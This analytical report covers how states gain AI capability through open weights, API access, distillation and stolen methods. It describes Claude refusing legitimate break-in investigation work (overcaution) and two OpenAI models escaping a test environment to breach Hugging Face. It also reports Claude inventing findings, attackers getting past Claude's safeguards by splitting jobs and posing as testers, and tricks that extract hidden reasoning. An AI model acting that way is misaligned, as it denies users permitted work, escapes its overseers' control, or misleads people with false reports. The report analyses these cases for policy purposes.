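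### Tasks that can wait and tasks that can't

For many government jobs, the required standard hardly changes. A model that translates intercepted letters well enough today will still do so next year, even if a better one comes out. Open models have now reached that standard for a lot of valuable work. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and office tasks behind Anthropic's rapid revenue growth. They add that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's celebrated R1 model of January 2025.

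In July 2026, a weaker open model was more useful than stronger closed ones for investigating one break-in. Two OpenAI models had escaped from their test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face first asked Claude models for help, but they refused much of the work because their safeguards could not distinguish analyzing an attack from launching one. The company then turned to GLM-5.2. According to Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026), it provided valuable information about how the intrusion had happened, even in a version Nvidia had compressed to run faster. A security service that investigates break-ins would probably have the same experience. Stealing a frontier model would also solve the problem of refusals, but at far greater expense.

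Open weights are a worse substitute when the task is breaking into well-defended software. UK AISI and CAISI gave Kimi K3 41 known flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs code from websites, and asked it to turn each one into an attack, ideally one that would let the attacker run any code on the victim's machine. Kimi K3 made partial progress on many of them but never got that far, while the best closed models succeeded on 20 of the 41 on average. An intelligence service that wanted such attacks in July could not have gotten them from Kimi K3, and a model three months ahead might have been worth a great deal to it.

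By October an open model could do something similar. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a collection of the group's findings, includes an experiment with GLM-5.3 and the Firefox browser. Firefox's developers publish the code that fixes a security flaw before the update reaches users, and an attacker can work backward from the fix to the flaw. GLM-5.3 built working attacks this way against six Firefox releases for about $1,000 each. The result shows that a state may need the newest model for a given task for only a few months, though it doesn't prove that GLM-5.3 would have succeeded where Kimi K3 failed, because the targets were different.

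Open models can become less useful to attackers as defenders improve. UK AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare, using closed models to find and fix flaws before open models can exploit them. If they use that time well, the easiest flaws will be gone when the open model is released. An attacker then needs a model at least as good as the defender's. But an older model may be enough against a hospital or ministry that rarely updates its software. According to public reports that the House committees cite, an attacker breached several of South Korea's largest banks in September and October with a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model.

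Intelligence analysis falls somewhere in between. An analyst may need to connect several facts scattered through thousands of pages. Mozilla reports that Google's closed Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% on a test of finding multiple items in very long texts, while DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 41%. A state could work around this weakness by splitting the material into smaller batches, though it might miss connections between them.

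### How governments use open models

The best-documented government user is China's military. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) summarizes the House committees' review of its purchasing records. In October 2024, the military wanted Zhipu's GLM models for an office network, where its staff could adapt them. In January 2026, it sought servers for a command system that could run both DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen. In a July 2026 notice, it specified DeepSeek for a cyber range, a practice network where personnel train for hacking operations, and asked for help with "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration".

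ChinaTechNews' *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026) lists writing medical records, supporting doctors' decisions and developing software among the more mundane uses. The military has looked into running several Chinese models for software work on isolated internal networks, where a foreign company's online service would not work.

These records show what the military wanted to buy but not how well the systems worked, and the committees did not identify any live operation that used DeepSeek. According to a summary in Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026), a Chinese translation of the CNAS report, the models of early 2026 could already support intelligence analysis and operational planning, but energy use and slow responses had kept them from wide deployment. A stolen model of similar size would have had the same problems.

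China would have these models even if its companies published nothing, because it could order them to hand over the weights. Its military's purchases are good evidence that models some months behind the frontier are useful to a state, but weaker evidence about how well downloading works for a country with no developers of its own.

Outside China, most public examples of governments using open models are research projects. UK AISI uses them for safety studies that require access to the weights, and both it and CAISI run Chinese models to test their capabilities. These projects are small, but they show that a government can operate open models independently. Running them for a whole ministry would take more work. In Mozilla's survey of developers, projects with open models were 12 percentage points less likely to reach everyday use than those with closed models, which Mozilla attributes to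 the tools for running open models rather than the models' abilities.

### Will developers keep giving models away?

A state that relies on openly released weights needs new releases to keep its models from falling further behind. It therefore depends on companies continuing to give away models that are expensive to make.

Developers have commercial reasons to release weights openly. Brookings notes that open-weight developers earn money by adapting models for customers, hosting them and selling software agents built on them. Companies that sell chips or cloud services also gain when more organizations run their own models, and many of them signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter from July. The signers, who include Nvidia, Amazon, Google, Meta and OpenAI, argue that open models increase competition and let customers control their own data. They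 also concede that nobody can recall weights once they are released.

China's government has its own reasons to support open releases. The House committees report that the State Council, China's cabinet, has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". Researchers at a state academy described a strategy of cheap exports that would make foreign users dependent on Chinese technology. Chinese developers are making heavy losses, which state investors and subsidized computing help to cover. The committees have an interest in portraying this as a threat, but the Chinese press has also celebrated the releases. People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) described Kimi K3.1 Pro as the world's largest open model and said that a growing number of Chinese companies had released models this year.

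Once customers depend on a product, however, its developer has less reason to give the next version away. Epoch AI's data already list some models as available only through an API, including Alibaba's Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus, and Muse Spark from Meta, once the best-known American publisher of open weights. New Chinese licenses require some large companies to negotiate separate terms, according to the House committees. A foreign intelligence service could ignore those terms, but it would have no weights to download if the developer withheld them.

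The committees also say that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. This seems to be the most serious threat to the supply of open weights. If open models become good enough to help other countries' armies and hackers, China will have the same reason to withhold them that American companies have had to withhold their most dangerous models.

American restrictions would matter less. Mozilla reports that by September, Washington had debated a ban on open weights and decided against it, and a major American lab had resumed publishing them. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the White House's voluntary review of new models does not cover open ones. The House committees' chairmen want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and critical infrastructure, but that would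 not stop another government from downloading them.

A disaster could change this quickly. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, a blog post from the same summer, argues that governments rarely act before a danger appears and then overreact, so the first serious attack with an open model would lead to a ban. That is plausible for the United States. A US ban would not bind Chinese developers such as Moonshot or Z.ai unless China joined it, though a bad enough attack might lead both governments to ban open models.

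More releases look likely over the next year, since Kimi K3.1 Pro and Amazon's Ergo were both published in the past five weeks. It is less certain that Chinese companies will keep publishing their best models. If they had stopped on December 3, countries without their own developers would still have Kimi K3.1 Pro, but it would be about nine months behind the frontier by June 2027 and fifteen by the end of that year. American companies might publish something better before then. If they didn't, a state that stole a frontier model now would no longer have to worry about a free one soon overtaking it.

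## How far does access through a company's API get a state?

The best closed models are better than any model a government can download, and companies sell access to most of them. An American ally can usually get access by signing a contract. Anthropic does not serve China, Russia or Iran, so users there have to hide who they are, typically by using an account that a middleman opened under a false identity.

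A state with an account can use the model directly, for instance to break into foreign networks. This gives it nearly everything the model can do for as long as the account stays open. The state can also distill the model into one of its own and keep part of that ability permanently.

### Putting the model to work

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed that hackers were using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into companies and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group attacked about 30 organizations and got into a handful of them.

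The hackers had written software that split each attack into small technical jobs, such as scanning a server or testing a password, and gave the jobs to separate copies of Claude. Each job looked harmless by itself. The hackers also told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defenses. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent two to six hours logging in to a database, copying the contents and sorting them by intelligence value. A person then spent five to twenty minutes reviewing the results.

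This was a serious espionage operation, and it took no stolen weights and little custom hacking software. Claude overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, including passwords that did not work, so people had to check its claims. A stolen copy would have had the same fault, but it would have kept running after Anthropic banned the attackers' accounts. Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts as it found them, and it warned the victims and the authorities.

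Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, describes a group that public reporting links to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian state hacking unit. The group targeted more than 20 organizations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and copied whole mailboxes from at least two makers of drone components. Its AI agents checked whether security products could detect its malware and, if so, rewrote the malware until it went undetected. This group and the other hackers in the report used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, not Anthropic's strongest models, Fable and Mythos.

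A ban slows such users down, but they often come back. In May 2026, Anthropic banned the accounts behind a platform that gave virologists, some of them linked to military institutions, covert access to American models. The operator was back within days. When Claude refused a request, the platform sent it to another company's model. Safeguards seem to have worked better than bans. A researcher who was adapting bird flu to mammals used only Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, because Anthropic's stronger models block such work. Anthropic thinks the weaker models gave limited help.

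For an intelligence service, a bigger drawback may be how much the supplier learns. Some users have exposed secrets to Anthropic without knowing they were using an American model, because the Chinese companies Moonshot and DeepSeek were quietly forwarding some of their customers' requests to Claude. One customer, probably connected to China's military, uploaded records from hundreds of surveillance cameras in Chengdu, some of them outside military sites, to find out whether a particular person was behaving abnormally. Another was working with data from an agency tied to Russia's defense ministry and exposed valid login details for a government database. Anthropic has now published descriptions of both cases.

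Direct use of the API suits work where a state can tolerate interruption or exposure. An ally of the United States is less likely to lose its account, but it still has to send its material to a foreign company.

### From prompts to a trained model

Distillation leaves the state with a model that nobody can switch off. The name comes from a 2015 technique for copying a large model, the teacher, into a smaller one, the student. A language model writes by giving every possible next token a probability and then choosing one. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains that in the original technique, the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities. If the teacher gives one token a 70% chance and another 20%, the student learns both numbers.

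Someone who uses a model through an API usually sees only the word it chose. The student therefore trains on the text of the answers. For a prompt *x* and an answer made of tokens *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on, training adjusts the student's weights to reduce

−[log *q*(*y*₁ | *x*) + log *q*(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) + …],

where *q* is the probability that the student gives to each token after seeing everything before it. Reducing this sum makes the student more likely to write what the teacher wrote. Developers use the same formula to train on any other text, so Interconnects prefers to call the teacher's answers "synthetic data".

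A distiller needs prompts that exercise the skill it wants to copy, and its own customers can supply them. The Chinese company Xiaomi saved conversations and coding sessions from users of its MiMo models and replayed them to Claude. Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi offered a free trial of one model partly to collect such sessions from developers abroad.

Chinese companies get American models' answers through proxy services, known as "transfer stations", that resell access to the models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) describes one service that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillers' requests with those of ordinary customers. Some resellers also save their customers' exchanges with Claude and sell the transcripts, so a company can buy training data without prompting Claude itself.

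The distiller then discards bad answers. It can run code to see whether it works, compare mathematical answers with known solutions, or have a strong model grade the rest. Z.ai put 770,609 exchanges through such a process over ten days in June, using Claude to clean up reasoning it had captured from Claude earlier.

The distiller then post-trains the student on the answers it keeps. The teacher can also help with reinforcement learning. DeepSeek, for example, had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria. But the student still has to attempt the tasks itself, which uses the distiller's own chips.

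A small project can be very cheap. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese documents, describes one from November 2024. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and had another OpenAI model translate them. They used the resulting 10,750 examples, in two languages, to train Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-72B. Any state with a few good engineers and a downloaded model could do something similar.

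### What the student learns and what it doesn't

Early attempts to copy a model by training on its answers mostly transferred its style rather than its knowledge. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained models of up to 13 billion parameters on answers from ChatGPT. The models picked up ChatGPT's confident manner, and human raters thought their answers were about as good as ChatGPT's own. But on more demanding tests, the models had gained little except on tasks that the training answers covered heavily.

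Later models' written reasoning gives a student model much more to learn from. *The Distillation Game* (2026) includes an experiment with Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model with 3 billion parameters. One version was trained only on questions and their final answers, while others were also trained on a commercial model's reasoning. The researchers then tested each version on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and MATH, a set of competition problems.

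| Training | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.76% | 1.01% |
| Questions and answers only | 3.43% | 11.25% |
| Reasoning from Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 51.75% | 12.09% |
| Reasoning from Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.57% | 16.33% |
| Reasoning from GPT-5.4 mini | 54.78% | 14.83% |

On the easy problems, training on the reasoning raised the student model's score from below 1% to more than 50%. Some of that gain may come from learning to answer in the expected form, since such a low starting score suggests that the untrained model often didn't. On the hard problems, the reasoning added only one to five points over training on answers alone. A model this small probably can't do much with advanced mathematical reasoning, however many examples it sees.

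The student's base model matters so much because distillation can teach a model to use abilities it gained in pre-training, but is a poor substitute for pre-training itself. Chinese developers start with base models hundreds of times larger than Llama-3.2-3B, so they should get more from the same answers, but they had to train those base models themselves.

Developers responded by hiding the reasoning. Claude now shows customers only a summary of it. According to *The Distillation Game*, models trained on summaries learn less than those trained on full reasoning, but usually more than those trained on answers alone.

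Distillers have found ways around this. Alibaba added a fixed instruction to each request that made Claude write out its reasoning before the answer. Another company sent more than 12,000 requests, each with a different trick, and then used the few tricks that worked in a larger campaign. DeepSeek and Moonshot exploited a code that Claude returns in place of its raw reasoning, so that the API can look the reasoning up later. They saved the code, opened a new session and got Claude to turn it back into the full text. The September disclosures are evidence that at least some distillers obtained full hidden reasoning. Sokhansanj (2026) had argued in July, in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, that there was no evidence of this.

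Long tasks are harder to distill than short ones. The training examples show what the teacher did in situations its own actions led to. A student that makes a small mistake ends up in a situation the examples don't cover, and may then make a worse mistake. Even without that effect, small differences in reliability compound over many steps. Suppose a teacher gets 99.9% of steps right, its student gets 99% right, and one wrong step ruins the task. The teacher would succeed on 99% of 10-step tasks and the student on 90%, but on 200-step tasks their success rates would fall to 82% and 13%.

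Real agents can often notice and fix their errors, so the gap would usually be smaller than this. Still, the pattern fits the UK AI Security Institute's finding that GLM-5.2 was further behind on a long simulated attack than on short exercises. A developer can reduce the problem by letting the student model practice long tasks and learn from its own mistakes. The developer has to supply realistic practice environments and a lot of computing for this, although Alibaba used Claude to help build some of its environments.

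The student can also pick up habits its developer doesn't want. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) reports experiments on students that learned from a teacher that tended to delete things. When both models had 8 billion parameters, the student chose deletion 35.5% of the time, compared with 1.2% without distillation. With 32 billion parameters, the figures were 22.8% and 6.6%. Results varied a lot between training runs, from 8.8% to 59.8% among the 8-billion-parameter students. A military that distilled a foreign model would want to test for such habits, particularly if it thought the supplier had planted one.

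The teacher's safeguards are less likely to carry over to the student, which a state may count as a benefit. Anthropic says its experiments show that distillation can improve a student's biology or hacking abilities even when the teacher's answers contain little about either subject, because general reasoning helps with both.

### The campaigns of 2026

Chinese companies, not the Chinese state, ran the largest known campaigns. In February, Anthropic reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had made more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. By September, the figures it reported were much higher.

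| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | 151 million (May to July) |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million (May to July) |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million (14 days in July) |
| Z.ai | – | 3.4 million (17 days in June and July) |
| Xiaomi | – | 400,000 (20 days in March and April) |
| MiniMax | 13 million | – |

These numbers are a rough guide at best. Z.ai used most of its exchanges to clean data it already had, and Moonshot and DeepSeek used some of theirs to answer their own customers. But the counts exclude any exchanges Anthropic failed to detect and any transcripts that companies bought from resellers, as SenseTime did.

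Even a huge campaign costs little by the standards of frontier AI. If each of Alibaba's exchanges returned 2,000 tokens, at $25 per million, Alibaba would have received 302 billion tokens for about $7.6 million. Long coding sessions also send the model a lot of text, which could multiply the bill a few times, while shared subscriptions and stolen credit cards would reduce it. The total is probably within a few times the $10 million that RAND allows for a routine operation by a leading state hacking group. But 302 billion tokens is small next to the trillions of words used in pre-training, so Alibaba still had to get most of its training data elsewhere.

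On September 8, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI made the accusation official in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They write that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai have extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness".

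Some of the agencies' details can't be right. They list twelve American models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. But DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* confirms the R1 date. The list includes GPT-5, released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September. Even Claude 3.7 came out a month after R1. Only GPT-4 and GPT-4o clearly existed early enough.

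DeepSeek published updated versions of V3 and R1 during 2025, and the agencies may have meant those. That would explain some of the list, but GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 were released too late even for the period the agencies give. The mistake doesn't cast much doubt on the campaigns, since Anthropic traced some of DeepSeek's accounts to individual researchers. But it does make the advisory poor evidence about why the original R1, the model that started the argument, was so good.

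The agencies write that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. This is at least possible, though Moonshot had only weeks to do it, since Fable 5 came out in June 2026 and Kimi K3 in July. It could have added Fable's answers late in post-training, but by then it must have built nearly all of the model.

### How much of China's progress is distillation?

The agencies call distillation the "core" of these companies' AI development. In the Reuters investigation carried by AsiaOne, a US official said Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work disagreed and described it as one of several factors, along with better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

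Toner told the Senate that distillation is unlikely to be the only reason, or even the main one, that China can follow American companies so closely. She thought several other factors were at least as important, including real innovation by Chinese scientists. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), a researcher's blog post, goes further and argues that Chinese companies would not suffer much without answers from frontier models, though it says these are an excellent way to get a new reasoning model started.

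China's commerce ministry rejects the whole complaint. It calls distillation a common and neutral technique that American companies also use, sometimes on Chinese models, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. Sokhansanj notes that Elon Musk acknowledged in court that his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent. The ministry's argument is a fair reply to the charge that distillation is improper in itself, though American companies don't need thousands of false identities to download Chinese models. It doesn't show how much Chinese companies have gained from distillation.

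The agencies argue mainly from the size and sophistication of the campaigns. But a company might send 151 million requests whether the answers are vital to it or just cheap and somewhat useful. In *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*, Wildeford and Bearman want sanctions on the companies involved, but even they accept that how much ability distillation transfers is "unclear and disputed". They point out that a developer has to work out how to combine the new data with its existing training, and that its model doesn't always improve as a result.

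Sokhansanj observed in July that DeepSeek had one of China's strongest models, although by Anthropic's first count it had made only 150,000 exchanges, far fewer than Moonshot or MiniMax. This suggests that a company can build a strong model without heavy distillation. The September figures weaken this argument, because they show DeepSeek making more than 800,000 exchanges a day in July. But those exchanges can't have contributed to V4 Pro, which CAISI had already assessed by then. DeepSeek may also have been distilling other companies' models all along, which Anthropic would not have seen.

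Comparing Russia with China suggests that a state needs more than API access to build a strong model. Anyone who can pay a proxy service can collect Claude's answers, and Russia has good reason to. Yet Wildeford and Bearman cite research showing that Russian military developers adapt Chinese open-weight models, because sanctions have kept the country from developing frontier models of its own. If access to a strong model's answers were most of what it takes, Russia should have a strong model by now. China has the chips, engineers and base models to make use of those answers.

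The clearest evidence would come from training the same base model twice, with and without the American models' answers. The Chinese companies may well have done this, but they have no reason to publish the results. Sokhansanj suggests that CAISI study the question, including whether open-weight models could improve a student model as much. CAISI could train one copy of an open base model on answers from Claude or GPT and another on the same number of answers from the best open model. If the two copies performed about equally well, cutting off access to American models would achieve little.

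That result would not be surprising, since Lambert argues in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that the best open-weight models are now strong enough to serve as teachers and may even be easier to distill from. Some of those models, though, got part of their own ability from Claude and GPT.

The other test is whether Chinese labs fall further behind when access gets harder. Anthropic improved its detection when it released Fable 5 in June, and made hidden reasoning harder to extract with Fable 5.1. Moonshot still released Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, 64 days behind the best closed models by one measure. This is only weak evidence against the view that distillation is the core of Chinese progress, since Moonshot could have collected its data earlier or from other American companies. If the gap widened over the next year while access to chips stayed the same,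 that would be much better evidence for the agencies' view.

For now, distillation most likely saves Chinese companies months of post-training work, but they would probably still have competitive models without it. According to Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill*, losing access would probably be a temporary setback for some of them. The loss would hurt independent companies such as Moonshot more than large technology groups that have plenty of data from their own products.

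### How suppliers can limit the route

Blocking accounts is the most obvious defense, but a fairly weak one. When Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 of Alibaba's accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second set. Anthropic now tries to trace accounts to the organization behind them and ban them together, and it can require suspicious users to prove their identity. Stricter checks would stop more distillers, but Toner warned that they would also catch legitimate customers, who might then go elsewhere.

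Suppliers can also make their answers less useful for training. The three agencies recommend that American companies do this by subtly altering their responses to suspected distillers. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) tests one method, in which the teacher model reasons properly and a second step rewrites its reasoning to make it worse for training. Two open student models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, did worse when trained on the rewritten text than on the originals. Telling the teacher to produce unhelpful reasoning barely worked, and left student models within 3% of their normal accuracy.

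A determined company would probably find ways around such defenses. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) points out that researchers have mostly tested them against attackers who don't adapt. A real distiller can choose its questions carefully, clean up the answers, or use API features that let it write the beginning of the model's reply. In other areas of AI security, many defenses that passed easy tests later failed against attackers who adapted. The agencies report that Chinese companies already check the quality of the answers they collect to detect tampering.

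Withholding a model works better. Anthropic had seen no attempts to distill its restricted models, Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview. Strong safeguards can have a similar effect on particular skills. Before releasing GLM-5.3, Z.ai tried to collect Fable's answers to hacking problems but found that the safeguards made them much less useful. It collected the data from Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's top model instead.

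Governments can withhold models too, even from allies. Chen and Li cite a *Financial Times* report that the US government used export controls to temporarily restrict foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models. A country that had built its public services around one of these models would have had to find a replacement quickly.

Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argues that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up as detection improves. Better detection won't make a model that a company has already trained any worse, but it puts the company's next model at risk. In 2024, the Shanghai researchers who trained Qwen on o1's answers also warned that too much distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

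A distiller can switch to a new model quickly, but only after the developer releases it. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Suppose a developer uses a new model internally for three months before selling it, and a distiller then needs two months to collect answers and train on them. Distillation alone would leave the distiller at least five months behind the developer. It could narrow that gap only through its own research and training. If the developer never sells the model, as Anthropic says of Model 2, the distiller has no answers to collect.

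## What can a state gain from learning the methods and hiring the researchers?

A company's staff know how they built a model even if the company never sells it. A state that learns what they know can use the same methods in its own models. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call these methods "algorithmic insights". The term covers every stage from pre-training to running the finished model, but excludes weights, raw data and public knowledge.

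One famous example is a one-sentence rule that researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI company, published in 2022: for a given amount of computing, build a smaller model and train it on more text. Training a language model takes about 6*ND* operations, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens in the training text. Developers had been making *N* too large and *D* too small. DeepMind's Chinchilla model had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It beat the company's older Gopher model, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, with roughly the same amount of computing.

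In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer. The developer then trains the main model to write answers that the second model scores highly. RLHF helped turn language models that only continued a piece of text into assistants that follow instructions.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use RLHF to explain how insights differ from weights. Stolen weights give a state one model that it can use immediately. A spy who learned about RLHF before it was published would have had no model to run, but the spy's country could have used the method to improve every language model it trained from then on.

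A training recipe is worth little to a state without the chips, data and engineers to follow it. Such a state could sell the recipe to a richer one, or look for insights about post-training or running models, which take few resources to apply. A small team could use those insights to improve a downloaded model without training its own from scratch.

### What a year of better methods is worth

Suppose a state has 20,000 chips and its methods are a year out of date. At RAND's figure of a threefold gain each year, learning the current methods would let it train models that would otherwise require 60,000 chips. The additional 40,000 chips would have cost $2 billion, at $50,000 each.

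More generally, if methods improve by a factor of *g* each year and a state is *m* months behind, catching up is worth

*g*^(*m*/12)

times the computing it already has. The answer depends heavily on *g*, and estimates of *g* vary.

| How far behind the state's methods are | Threefold yearly gain | Sixfold | Tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 times its compute | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 6 months | 1.7 | 2.4 | 3.2 |
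| 12 months | 3 | 6 | 10 |
| 24 months | 9 | 36 | 100 |

The threefold figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) and covers progress only up to 2023. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates about sixfold, using newer models. Davidson (2026) mentions rumors of tenfold gains inside AI companies in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*

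Ho and colleagues combined the results of 38 tests to give each of 179 models a single capability score, *C*. They assumed that

*C* = *k* log *F* + *b*,

where *F* is training compute and *b* measures the quality of the methods. To find *k*, they compared models of different sizes that Meta had trained in the same way, and got an average of 0.168. Among leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given score therefore fell by a factor of

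exp(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 5.9

each year. But they had only three families of models from which to estimate *k*, and the families disagreed. The plausible range runs from no gain at all to fiftyfold.

Anthropic's recent disclosures fit the higher estimates better than the lower ones. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, wrote that better algorithms have been the main source of growth in model capabilities in recent years, but also called compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Another co-founder, Sam McCandlish, said that most of the Claude models released this year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), McCandlish believes that Anthropic trains its models more efficiently than its competitors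 do, although it can't see their figures. If that is right, a spy at Anthropic could learn methods that even other American companies lack.

Aschenbrenner estimates that learning the secrets would have the same effect as multiplying a rival's compute by ten to a hundred, which requires a long lead. If methods improve threefold a year, a tenfold gain takes 25 months and a hundredfold gain takes 50. If they improve sixfold a year, those gains take about 15 and 31 months. Aschenbrenner expected American labs to be years ahead if they kept their secrets. But China's best released models trail by roughly three to six months in general ability. If its methods are equally far behind, learning the American ones would have the same effect as multiplying its compute by about 1.3 to 2.4.

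Even that may be too much, because part of the lag comes from having fewer chips. If methods improve threefold a year and training compute grows fivefold, effective compute grows fifteenfold a year, or about 3.9-fold in six months. A developer with the same methods as the leader but a quarter of its compute would trail by about six months. Chinese companies have fewer chips than American ones, so their methods may be nearly as good. But distillation could be hiding weaknesses in their methods, and American labs may have better methods that they haven't yet used in a released model.

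### Gains that appear only at large scale

The conversion into chips assumes that a method helps everyone equally, but some methods help a developer much more if it has a lot of computing power. Davidson illustrates this with invented numbers for a mixture of experts, a network divided into parts that uses only a few of them for each token. In the illustration, this design makes a training run of 10²⁰ operations 1.1 times as efficient and a run of 10²⁵ operations four times as efficient.

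*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) looked for this effect in real models. The researchers wanted to explain an earlier estimate that language-model training became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They trained small models with and without various improvements from that period, and together the improvements accounted for less than a tenfold gain.

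Most of the missing gain seems to come from the transformer, the network design that nearly all language models now use in place of the older LSTM. The transformer's advantage grew with the quality of the model. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the transformer and the Chinchilla rule account for 88% of the gains they could reconstruct, on a logarithmic scale. Their largest model had only 29 million parameters, so their estimates for large models extend the trend far beyond the sizes they tested.

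If they are right, a country with a few hundred chips could steal a frontier lab's training methods and find that much of what it stole made no difference at the scale it could train at. China would lose less of the benefit. In another example, Davidson supposes that a company's new methods are about 3 times as efficient as last year's at the scale of its latest model, and still 2.5 times as efficient with a third of that compute.

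These results also give some reason to doubt that secrets have been decisive so far. Google researchers published the transformer in 2017, and DeepMind published the Chinchilla rule five years later. A spy could have told their government about both before publication, but afterward any country with engineers who read research papers could learn them from the papers.

### How long a secret lasts

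An insight loses its value when something better replaces it or when others find it for themselves. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that some insights give an advantage for only weeks, while others may stay valuable for years.

The method for training reasoning models was a short-lived secret. OpenAI released the first version of o1 in September 2024 without explaining in detail how it had trained the model. In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1 and published a similar method. Competitors had already learned from o1 that the approach worked, which was the most useful thing to know. They can't learn about a trick that makes training more stable by looking at the product, so they may take much longer to find it.

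Suppose a state learns a method *r* months before its own researchers would have discovered it or read about it, and needs *s* months to test it and train a model with it. For about *r* − *s* months, the theft puts the state ahead of where it would otherwise have been. If the method behind o1 had leaked on the day of its release, a lab that needed two months to use it would have been about two months ahead of DeepSeek's actual timetable. A leak a year before the release would have been far more valuable.

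A spy who stays in place is also much more useful to a state than a single theft. Dean measures the security of algorithmic secrets by how much of each month's most important new information an attacker can get. A state that regularly got this information could keep its methods close to the frontier and use each improvement in its next model.

Learning the leading labs' methods and hiring their researchers used to be less valuable, because the labs published most of their methods. In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner noted that they had stopped, and predicted that American labs would pull far ahead unless their secrets leaked. He also predicted that key breakthroughs would leak to China within 12 to 24 months. That period ended in mid-2026 with Chinese models only a few months behind American ones. The secrets may have leaked, Chinese researchers may have found equivalents themselves,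 or the secrets may have mattered less than he thought.

DeepSeek's work shows that Chinese researchers can produce valuable insights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite reports that its V3 and R1 models competed with leading American models on several tests after training with about a tenth of the compute and budget. But DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million covered only the final training run, not earlier research, and analysts put its total spending on hardware at well over $500 million.

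### Why methods are easier to take than weights

Dean compares 1 kilobyte of important secrets, about a paragraph of text, with a 2-terabyte weight file. He writes that stealing the secrets takes about a million times less bandwidth, but his own figures give a much larger ratio:

2,000,000,000,000 bytes / 1,000 bytes = 2 billion.

At a megabyte per second, an attacker would need 23 days to copy the weights but only a thousandth of a second to copy a paragraph describing a method. A developer can limit how much data leaves its servers and hope to notice a three-week transfer. Such a limit won't keep a paragraph from getting out, and an employee could also memorize the paragraph.

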